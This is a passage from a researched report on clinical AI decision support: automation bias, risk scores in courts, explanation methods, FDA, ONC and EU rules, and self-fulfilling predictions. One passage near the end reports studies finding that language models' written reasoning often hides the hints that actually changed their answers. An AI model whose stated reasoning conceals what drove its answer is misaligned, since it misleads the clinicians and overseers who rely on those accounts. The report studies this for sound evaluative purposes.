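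That advice considers how often the tool is wrong, but not how much each error matters. More than 30% of patients with an untreated clot die. Yet radiologists diagnosed a clot in only 2% to 3% of the scans that the AI had cleared. A careful search of those scans nearly always found nothing, and people might be expected to stop searching when that happens.

The radiologists also rejected fewer of the AI's flags over time, from about 30% in the first year to 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot say whether the radiologists had learned that the tool was usually right, had grown complacent, or wanted to avoid liability for a missed clot. Answering this would require knowing which of the rejected flags were correct. Some patients had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had rejected the first flag, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in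 65% of the later scans and that there was one in 31%. But very few patients had a second scan, and a clot can form or dissolve within a month.

Very different habits can also produce the same agreement rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image behind an alert. The radiologists who did this least and those who did it most both agreed with about 81% of flags, while a group in between agreed with 91%. The least active group may have been ignoring the tool, and the most active may have been checking it closely.

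Fatigue is another common explanation, though the data test it only weakly. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the registry entry for the trial in Pakistan, lists time pressure and fatigue among the possible causes of automation bias. If tired radiologists defer more, they should reject fewer flags at night. They did reject fewer, 15.4% at night compared with 18.5% during the day, but the difference could be due to chance.

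### Judges and child-protection screeners

Outside medicine, people who overrule a score sometimes disagree with its purpose rather than its accuracy. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) studied judges in Virginia who saw a risk score when sentencing people for felonies. The judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges remained lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because young people seem less to blame. If we assess these judges only on reoffending, their leniency counts as under-reliance on the score, but it may reflect a judgement about what a sentence is for.

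Discretion can also lead to racial disparities. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without cash bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants at the same risk level.

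Risk scores do not always have much influence on decisions. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2023) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment for each arrested person. Seeing it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what the arrested people did afterwards. A later analysis by the same group, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), found that the recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have made them less accurate.

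The most encouraging case comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners use a score that estimates the risk to a child to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and found that screeners were more likely to depart from the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

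Unlike the doctors in the opening example, who simply became more or less willing to follow advice, these screeners could sometimes recognise bad advice. They could check it against the caller's report and the family's history, whereas a radiologist reading an unmarked mammogram has only the image the AI has already examined. The Allegheny result comes from one agency and one kind of fault, so it does not show that screeners would notice an error that fitted the caller's story.

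### What the remedies gain and cost

Recording their own opinion first takes doctors longer, but it makes them search before they can be discouraged by an AI that flags nothing. However, people can become attached to what they have written. The doctors who tested RareLens kept many wrong first answers, and Everett and colleagues found that final diagnoses were better when the AI gave its answer first. Recording an opinion first may therefore suit tasks where the main danger is a missed finding better than tasks where the AI is much better than the doctor.

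*To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of forcing people to reflect. Its 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in meals to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it to appear, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Together, these designs made people follow wrong suggestions less often than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared from the start, but they did not eliminate the problem. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. A hospital that adopted such a design would have to expect complaints, and perhaps attempts to get around it.

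The evidence for training is weaker. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The course may have helped somewhat, but everyone in the trial had taken it, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Medical training may protect people more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 residents received wrong AI risk estimates for breast images, and those further along in their training were much less likely to follow them. That protection takes years to acquire, and people who have it may also tend to ignore good advice, as Logg's experts did.

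Feedback doesn't always help people learn when to trust a machine. Berger and colleagues found better results in experiments that provided it, but Dietvorst's participants saw the true answer after each forecast and learned to avoid the machine, even though it forecast better than they did. They saw all its misses and apparently gave too little weight to their own, which were larger.

An easy way to reduce under-reliance is to let people adjust the algorithm's answer slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even within narrow limits, and that they forecast better as a result. When the algorithm is the better forecaster, many of the adjustments will make its answers worse, but a tight limit keeps the added error small. This works for a number such as a predicted grade,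 but is harder to apply to a yes-or-no diagnosis because nobody can adjust one slightly.

A newer approach is to warn doctors about particular answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which averaged the verdicts of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9. Because the rating differs from case to case, it can in principle help doctors both follow fewer wrong recommendations and overrule fewer right ones, which a general warning cannot. But the doctor now also depends on the three other models,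 which may easily detect an error that a researcher has planted but be much less likely to detect one that they would have made themselves.

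## Do transparent predictions help clinicians decide?

A doctor who could tell when an AI system was right or wrong would rarely follow a bad prediction or overrule a good one. Many researchers and regulators hope transparency will give doctors this ability. But "transparency" can mean at least five kinds of information, and each lets a doctor check something different.

Imagine a 71-year-old woman on a surgical ward, two days after a bowel operation. Software that reads her electronic record predicts a 30% chance that she will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within twelve hours. Her doctor would start antibiotics at 20%. (All the figures for this patient are invented.)

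### Five kinds of information about one prediction

The developer can publish facts about the system, such as its intended use, the patients whose records trained it and its accuracy in tests. If those patients all came from medical wards, the doctor has a reason to doubt the 30%, because surgery can raise the heart rate and white cell count without any infection. But these facts are the same for every patient, so the doctor cannot learn from them that somebody mislabelled this woman's blood sample.

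The 30% already expresses uncertainty about what will happen to her, but the software can also show how uncertain that estimate is. For example, it might show that her latest white cell count is missing and that, depending on the result, her risk could be anywhere from 10% to 55%. If the doctor has to decide at once, this range doesn't change the decision, because 30% is still the best estimate. If the laboratory can supply the count in twenty minutes, waiting may be worthwhile, because the result could take her risk below 20%.

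If the model is too complicated to read, a second program can explain its prediction afterwards by testing how the model responds to different inputs. One popular method gives each fact about the patient a score, called a Shapley value after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Suppose only two facts about the woman are unusual: a fast heart rate and a high level of lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during sepsis. The program replaces each with a typical value and records what the model predicts.

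| Heart rate | Lactate | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 5% |
| Fast | Typical | 10% |
| Typical | High | 15% |
| Fast | High | 30% |

If the program adds the fast heart rate first, the risk rises by 5 percentage points, and the lactate then adds 20. In the opposite order, the lactate adds 10 and the heart rate then adds 15. The Shapley value is each finding's average contribution over both orders, which is 10 for the heart rate and 15 for the lactate. Together they account for the rise from 5% to 30%.

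The doctor can check both facts against the monitor and the laboratory report. But the scores are easy to misread. Suppose the doctor knows that the woman's heart is racing because she is in pain, and so subtracts the heart rate's 10 points. That gives 20%, which is just enough to treat. But for a patient with high lactate and a typical heart rate, the model predicts 15%, which is too low. The scores don't show that the two signs together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

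For an image, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts that most affect the prediction. If the woman had a chest X-ray and the software predicted pneumonia, a bright patch over the lower left lung would show the doctor where to look, but not whether the prediction was based on an infection, fluid or the shadow of a tube.

Some models are simple enough for a doctor to understand without a second program to explain them. A bedside score called qSOFA gives a patient with a suspected infection one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Two or more points indicate a higher risk of death. The doctor can check the points for mistakes and see that the score doesn't account for a recent operation, but still needs data from patients to know how accurate the score is.

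Finally, a language model can write out its reasoning. It might write that the woman's lactate has doubled since the morning, that a leak from the bowel is a common cause of infection at this stage, and that her risk is therefore high. The doctor can check each statement against the record and a textbook, but has no way to check whether these statements produced the prediction. The prediction may instead have been based on a nurse's note that the surgeon was worried.

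### Why people want transparency

The main reason to make predictions transparent is to help clinicians catch errors. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical imaging models, describes how these models come to rely on irrelevant parts of an image, or on features that happened to accompany a disease in the training data. They then look more accurate than they are until someone tests them on data from elsewhere. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gives the example of records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on those records could learn that being female lowers the risk of heart failure. If doctors could see that the model was using a patient's sex in this way, they might discount its prediction.

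Patients have their own reasons to want transparent predictions. Before agreeing to a treatment, a patient may want to know that software influenced the advice and how often the software is wrong for people like them. If a hospital refuses a patient treatment because of a risk score, the patient may also want to contest the decision, and would need to know which facts the score used in case one is false.

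### What the rules require

US law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, gives its current interpretation of this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026).

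The FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, how they built it, and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should also report relevant unknowns, such as missing or unexpected data, and explain how its logic applies to that patient. The FDA does not specify a method for doing this, such as a heat map. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developer discloses that it was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The tool still fails the condition because doctors cannot tell which parts of the record it uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which variables mattered most.

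Software for urgent decisions also fails, because the FDA thinks a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the revised guidance moves this limit from one criterion to another without changing its effect, and still does not define "time-critical".

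Transparency would not exempt the sepsis software or the X-ray software from regulation, because the FDA lists sepsis alarms among its examples of devices and the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. Developers of less urgent tools can in effect choose between showing doctors the basis of the advice and accepting regulation as a device. If they show it, the doctor's ability to review the advice replaces the regulator's review, which may be a weak safeguard if doctors seldom catch errors this way.

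The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems under a separate set of rules. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that these rules require developers who supply a predictive tool with a certified system to provide detailed information about it, which ONC calls an AI "model card". A rule of October 2026 removes this requirement from 28 December 2026, along with duties to manage the tool's risks, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Developers may still owe hospitals similar information under their contracts, FDA rules or laws against discrimination.

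ONC's reasons were that developers had reported little interest in the information among clinical users and that, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the information lacked demonstrated clinical utility. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Low use by clinicians is weak evidence that the cards were useless. A doctor treating patients has little reason to read about a model's training data, but the committee deciding whether to buy the model has good reason to, and it needs to read the card only once.

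Most AI that needs outside review as a medical device is "high-risk" under the European Union's AI Act. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. They need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so an accurate system that gives no explanations can comply.

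Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. It covers only certain systems that the Act lists, including software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. A medical device is not listed merely because it is a medical device. A patient who had to wait because of the sorting software could invoke Article 86, but one whose pneumonia was missed by an ordinary X-ray tool probably could not. A 2026 amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

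### Readable models, tested models and false hope

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that hospitals and courts should avoid models that need a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation computed afterwards cannot match the model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some patients, and the doctor does not know which ones.

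Rudin also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure, many models often predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. In one of her examples, a three-line rule based on age, sex and the number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. A defendant could check such a rule for mistakes, but COMPAS can use more than a hundred facts, and a typing error in any of them may go unnoticed.

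People who inspect a readable model can also discover that it has learned something dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes models that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. The models had learned that asthma lowers the risk, because doctors in the hospitals that supplied the data had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. The researchers could see the problem in a readable model, but they could not have been sure of finding every such problem in a neural network trained on the same data.

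The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody fully understands why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. Doctors were justified in using both drugs because they had evidence that patients got better. But plausible explanations of how a treatment works have often led doctors to use treatments that trials later showed to be useless or harmful. London therefore wants hospitals to demand evidence that a model is accurate at a specific task, and to use the model only for that task. He could say that nobody in the asthma case had tested the models as a guide to which patients to send home.

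The comparison with drugs has a weakness because a lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model's inputs change with the scanner, the patients and the way staff keep records. Testing a model in one hospital is therefore weaker evidence of how well it will work in another, and the second hospital may need a way to notice if the model stops working. Continued testing, which someone would have to carry out, could serve this purpose instead of an explanation.

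Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) share London's preference for testing. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, they argue that a heat map leaves the doctor with the hardest step, which is working out what the model responded to in the highlighted area. If the bright patch covers the diseased part of the lung, the doctor is likely to assume that the model saw the disease, but it may have reacted to something else in the same place. They also point out that the explanations are usually not tested for accuracy. They think explanations can help developers and auditors study how a model behaves in general, but they object to using one to reassure a doctor or patient about a single prediction.

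One reply to London and Ghassemi is that doctors will not use a system they cannot understand. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* describes this as the main barrier to adoption, and suggests holding AI to the standard we expect of human reasoning rather than asking for every computational step. Human experts also give reasons after the fact, which may not be why they decided as they did. But this first reply is about adoption, and an explanation that persuades doctors to use a bad model does harm. Another reply is that explanations differ, so better methods may not fail as heat maps did. Both replies depend on whether explanations help people reject wrong predictions in particular, which experiments can test.

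### Heat maps over the wrong bones

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical test. It gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. After two cases without AI, each saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

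One biased model predicted pneumonia in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Someone who knew what to look for could have seen from the heat maps that the prediction was worthless.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

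The changes are relative to the 73.0% that participants scored without AI. With the biased models, the heat maps recovered 2.3 of the lost points, with an interval of −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment does not rule out that heat maps help somewhat, but even at the top of that interval, participants would have done worse with the biased models than without AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss with heat maps in a passage about transparency backfiring, but participants lost more without them. The heat maps failed to protect participants from the biased models, but the experiment does not show that they did harm. It also did not test whether people could learn to read them better.

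Heat maps add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the last increase could be due to chance. The surgeons saw the three versions in sequence, so some of the improvement may come from looking at the same scans again. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they assessed, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

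Some studies have been more favourable to explanations. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made clinicians more accurate, but the clinicians saw only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with the AI looks like an improvement, even a persuasive explanation with no content. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* mentions a stronger study that included both correct and incorrect advice, in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

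The form of the explanation also matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate when the AI pointed to features of the image than when it compared the image with typical examples. They were also more willing to accept the AI's advice, largely without realising that the explanation had influenced them.

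### When the human and the AI are equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that much of the earlier research in favour of explanations tested an AI far more accurate than its users, so any design that made users defer more would have improved their results. They chose three tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's prediction. The researchers found these words using LIME, a method that varies the input slightly and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction.

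For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence achieved synergy, reaching 89%. When they also saw an explanation, they reached 88%. The other two tasks also showed synergy in every condition and no significant benefit from explanations. Explanations written by a person did no better than those computed by a program, so the poor quality of explanations was probably not the only problem.

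The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer and law school tasks, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. An explanation makes an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing them led people to rely on the AI less.

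In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a similar test of readable models. They asked people to predict the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some people saw the formula and its weights, and others saw only its output. Those who saw the formula could better anticipate its predictions. But when the formula made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, they were worse at noticing and correcting it, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them. This counts against Rudin's hope that users will catch errors as they work. It doesn't count against the other part of Rudin's case, that experts can find errors by examining a model before anyone uses it, as they did with the asthma problem in the pneumonia models.

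### Does it help to show uncertainty?

A well-calibrated confidence score has an advantage over an argument because it can lower trust as well as raise it. In each of the two review tasks, Bansal and colleagues split the 50 reviews at the AI's median confidence, about 89%. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes fell in the less confident half, so a person with limited time would have known to check those reviews first.

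The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the confidence score, because nobody saw the AI's answers without one. The researchers also tried highlighting the case for both answers when the AI was unsure and for only one when it was confident. People then agreed with its unsure answers less often, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, possibly because they still did not know which answer was right.

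Medical evidence also gives reason for caution. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists saw probabilities and did worse when these were in the uncertain middle range. The 2026 trial of traffic-light ratings cannot isolate the ratings' effect, because the same physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy. Doctors also need to know whether a "70% confidence" score is a calibrated probability or an uncalibrated model output.

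An AI can also express uncertainty by listing possible diagnoses, as doctors do themselves. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some saw a list of five diagnoses from GPT-4, ordered by likelihood, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists still gave it as their answer in 63% to 80% of cases. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation followed it in only 25% to 31% of the cases where it was wrong. The comparison is rough because the two versions made different mistakes, but it doesn't support the idea that a list of alternatives keeps doctors from settling on the first.

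### When the model writes its own reasons

Another group in the same experiment saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and did best. They were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis without reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

The study's other results make this doubtful. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, raising its accuracy from 75% to 80%, so some radiologists may have done better simply because they received better advice. The advantage of seeing the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. But the reasoning had no significant effect in the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also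 followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, much like those who did not see it. The reasoning may have helped them accept good advice, but there is little sign that it helped them reject bad advice.

Experience may offer some protection against wrong advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on how explanations, some written by language models, affect the diagnosis of skin conditions. Lay people followed wrong advice more often when they saw the explanations, while experienced physicians resisted it better.

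Citations should be easier to check than reasoning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

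The citations helped indicate whether CORA's answer was right. When most physicians who rated a question thought at least one source supported the answer, it was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. These figures imply that CORA alone was right about 88% of the time on those questions, so the physicians might have scored higher still by always following it.

| Situation | Physicians saw a supporting source | Physicians saw none |
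|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 | 23 of 25 |

Physicians usually gave up their own right answer when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one, but almost never when they found no support. The second row contains only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting sources at random. Some physicians may have been persuaded by the answer first and then read the source generously, although they were instructed to judge the two separately. All the physicians saw citations, so the study also cannot show whether CORA would have helped less without them.

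Even a sound argument may not be the one that led the model to its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models often switched to the answer the cue suggested, and their explanations justified it without mentioning the cue. The AI company Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), comparing each model's answers with and without a hint in the question. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

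These tests were not medical, and both models date from early 2025. But medical records contain many hints, such as a referral letter that names the suspected disease. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 often repeated the diagnoses the doctor had given it. If a model repeats a colleague's guess and supports it with a textbook argument, the doctor may count the same guess twice, an error called correlation neglect.

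Written reasoning is still useful because a doctor can check whether the woman's lactate has really doubled, and the answer matters for her care however the model arrived at the 30%. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues for this shift from explaining a model to verifying its statements. A false statement in the reasoning is a good reason to distrust the conclusion, but true statements are a weaker reason to trust it, because the model may have left out evidence against it.

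### Matching the information to the purpose

A hospital deciding whether to buy the sepsis software needs facts about the system, above all its accuracy on patients like the hospital's own. An explanation of a single prediction can't replace them. ONC is ceasing to require this kind of information, but a hospital can still insist on it in the contract.

A doctor deciding about one patient benefits most from a calibrated probability and a warning about missing or unusual data. Specific claims that the doctor can check also help, provided someone has time to check them and does. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, likewise recommends telling users about a system's intended use, limitations, uncertainty and evidence, and warns that most explanation methods make a system look more interpretable than it is.

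Heat maps and feature scores are better suited to developers and auditors, who can look at thousands of them. One heat map that highlights a patient's collarbone is easy to dismiss as noise, but if the collarbone is highlighted in most patients over 80, the model has probably learned to recognise age. An auditor can then test this without relying on the heat maps, by comparing the model's accuracy in older and younger patients.

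A patient who wants to contest a decision has the strongest claim to a readable model, because they can correct a false input and recalculate the result. If the model is not readable, the hospital can rerun it with the corrected input, and the patient learns more from this than from a list of feature scores. A patient choosing a treatment instead needs to know that software was involved, how often it is wrong for people like them, and what the doctor thought of its advice.

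*AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* cites a review that allows opaque models in low-risk screening but requires full explanations for high-risk treatment. This rule is harder to follow when time is short. Sepsis is one of the most dangerous conditions on a ward, but the doctor may have only minutes to act, so most checks on the model have to happen before it raises an alarm.

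## How can an accurate prediction lead to a bad decision?

A doctor can understand a prediction, confirm that it is accurate, and still harm the patient by acting on it. A model learns from what happened to past patients, which depended partly on how doctors treated them, so it predicts what will happen if doctors keep treating patients the same way. To make a decision, the doctor needs to know how the outcome would differ between one action and another, which statisticians call the causal effect of the action.

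The distinction matters most for predictions about the future. The doctor's choice of treatment doesn't change whether a patient had a tumour on the day of the scan, but it does affect the patient's chance of being alive in a year.

Consider again the patient who dreads a serious bleed twice as much as a second blood clot, and who should therefore take a preventive drug if the risk of a clot without it is above 10%. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a risk of 8.4%, so the doctor withholds the drug. But half of the similar patients in the model's data were taking the drug, which prevents 60% of clots, and doctors had chosen them more or less at random. The 8.4% is then the average of a 4.8% risk among treated patients and a 12% risk among untreated ones. This patient's risk without the drug is 12%, which is above the 10% threshold, so the doctor should have prescribed it.

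### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

This mistake was more dangerous in the pneumonia models that rated asthma patients as low-risk because such patients had gone straight to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues trace these models to a mid-1990s project meant to help hospitals decide whom to admit and whom to treat at home. The asthma pattern was discovered because one of the project's systems produced rules that people could read.

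The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Besides receiving intensive care, patients with asthma may have noticed breathing trouble sooner and reached hospital earlier, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the project. The low predicted risk was therefore correct for patients who would receive the usual care, but the hospitals wanted to use the prediction to decide who would receive that care.

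Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma rule made the predictions more accurate for those patients. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the networks, but they chose the simpler model in case other such patterns remained. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 patients, it also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason.

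A doctor might notice the asthma problem from a single patient, since doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The chest pain pattern would be much harder to spot, and a doctor who sees only "low risk" cannot tell which facts lowered the estimate. People who know how the hospital treats its patients can find such patterns more reliably by reading the whole model. Researchers can also build a causal model, which estimates what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment. But this requires data on similar patients who received each treatment. If every asthma patient went to intensive care, the records cannot show what would happen to one who was sent home.

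### Predictions that come true because people act on them

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast each patient's tumour grows, and it reserves radiotherapy for those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats patients who gain little and withholds treatment from those who would have gained most. The untreated patients die sooner, as the model predicted, so its predictions can look better once the hospital starts using them.

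This invented example shows how this affects the model's apparent accuracy. A hospital has two groups of 100 patients each, with predicted survival of 30% and 70%. The predictions were exactly right when the hospital treated everyone. It then stopped treating the first group, and that group's survivors fell from 30 to 10.

| Predicted survival | Survived, before | Died, before | Survived, after | Died, after |
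|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 70 | 10 | 90 |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |

The AUC here compares every survivor with every patient who died, and ties again count half. Before the change, there were 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs. The survivor had the higher prediction in 70 × 70 = 4,900, and the predictions were tied in 4,200, so the AUC was (4,900 + 2,100) / 10,000, or 0.70. After the change, there were 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs. The survivor had the higher prediction in 70 × 90 = 6,300, and the predictions were tied in 3,000, so the AUC was (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600, or 0.81. The model looks considerably better even though twenty more people have died, because withdrawing treatment has made the two groups more different.

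A model's AUC can also fall when its use helps patients. If the hospital had instead used the predictions to give the first group extra treatment, and its survivors had risen from 30 to 50, the AUC would have fallen to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would then scrap it even though it had saved 20 lives, but would keep it in the earlier case, where using it led to 20 more deaths.

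Checking calibration would at least show that something had changed, since the model still predicts 30% survival for a group in which only 10% now survive. But a model that saves lives also loses its calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with two groups of patients, that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on it, either nobody's treatment changed or the change didn't affect the outcome.

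The theory assumes that the hospital had previously treated either everyone or no one. In that case, knowing which it was, whether the model predicts a good or bad outcome, and whether the AUC rose or fell is enough to tell whether the model did harm. Real hospitals rarely do either, so the rule is only a rough guide. The radiotherapy case is also hypothetical, but doctors do use prognostic scores in this way for small cell lung cancer, to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment the doctors expect to be futile. That is sensible if the treatment does little for those patients, but the score does not measure how much the treatment helps them.

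A doctor can't detect a self-fulfilling prediction from a single case. If the model gives a patient a poor chance of survival and the doctor withholds treatment as a result, the patient's death seems to confirm that the model was right. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial that randomly gives the model to some clinicians and not others, then compares their patients' outcomes. Comparing outcomes before and after the hospital adopted the model is a weaker test, because other things in the hospital may have changed at the same time.

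### What monitoring can and cannot detect

Successful treatment makes it harder for hospitals and regulators to catch a failing model by checking its accuracy after it goes into use, as they often hope to do. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated clinicians who prevented bad outcomes by treating patients a model had flagged. The model never got worse, but when the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, its sensitivity appeared about 40% lower than it really was.

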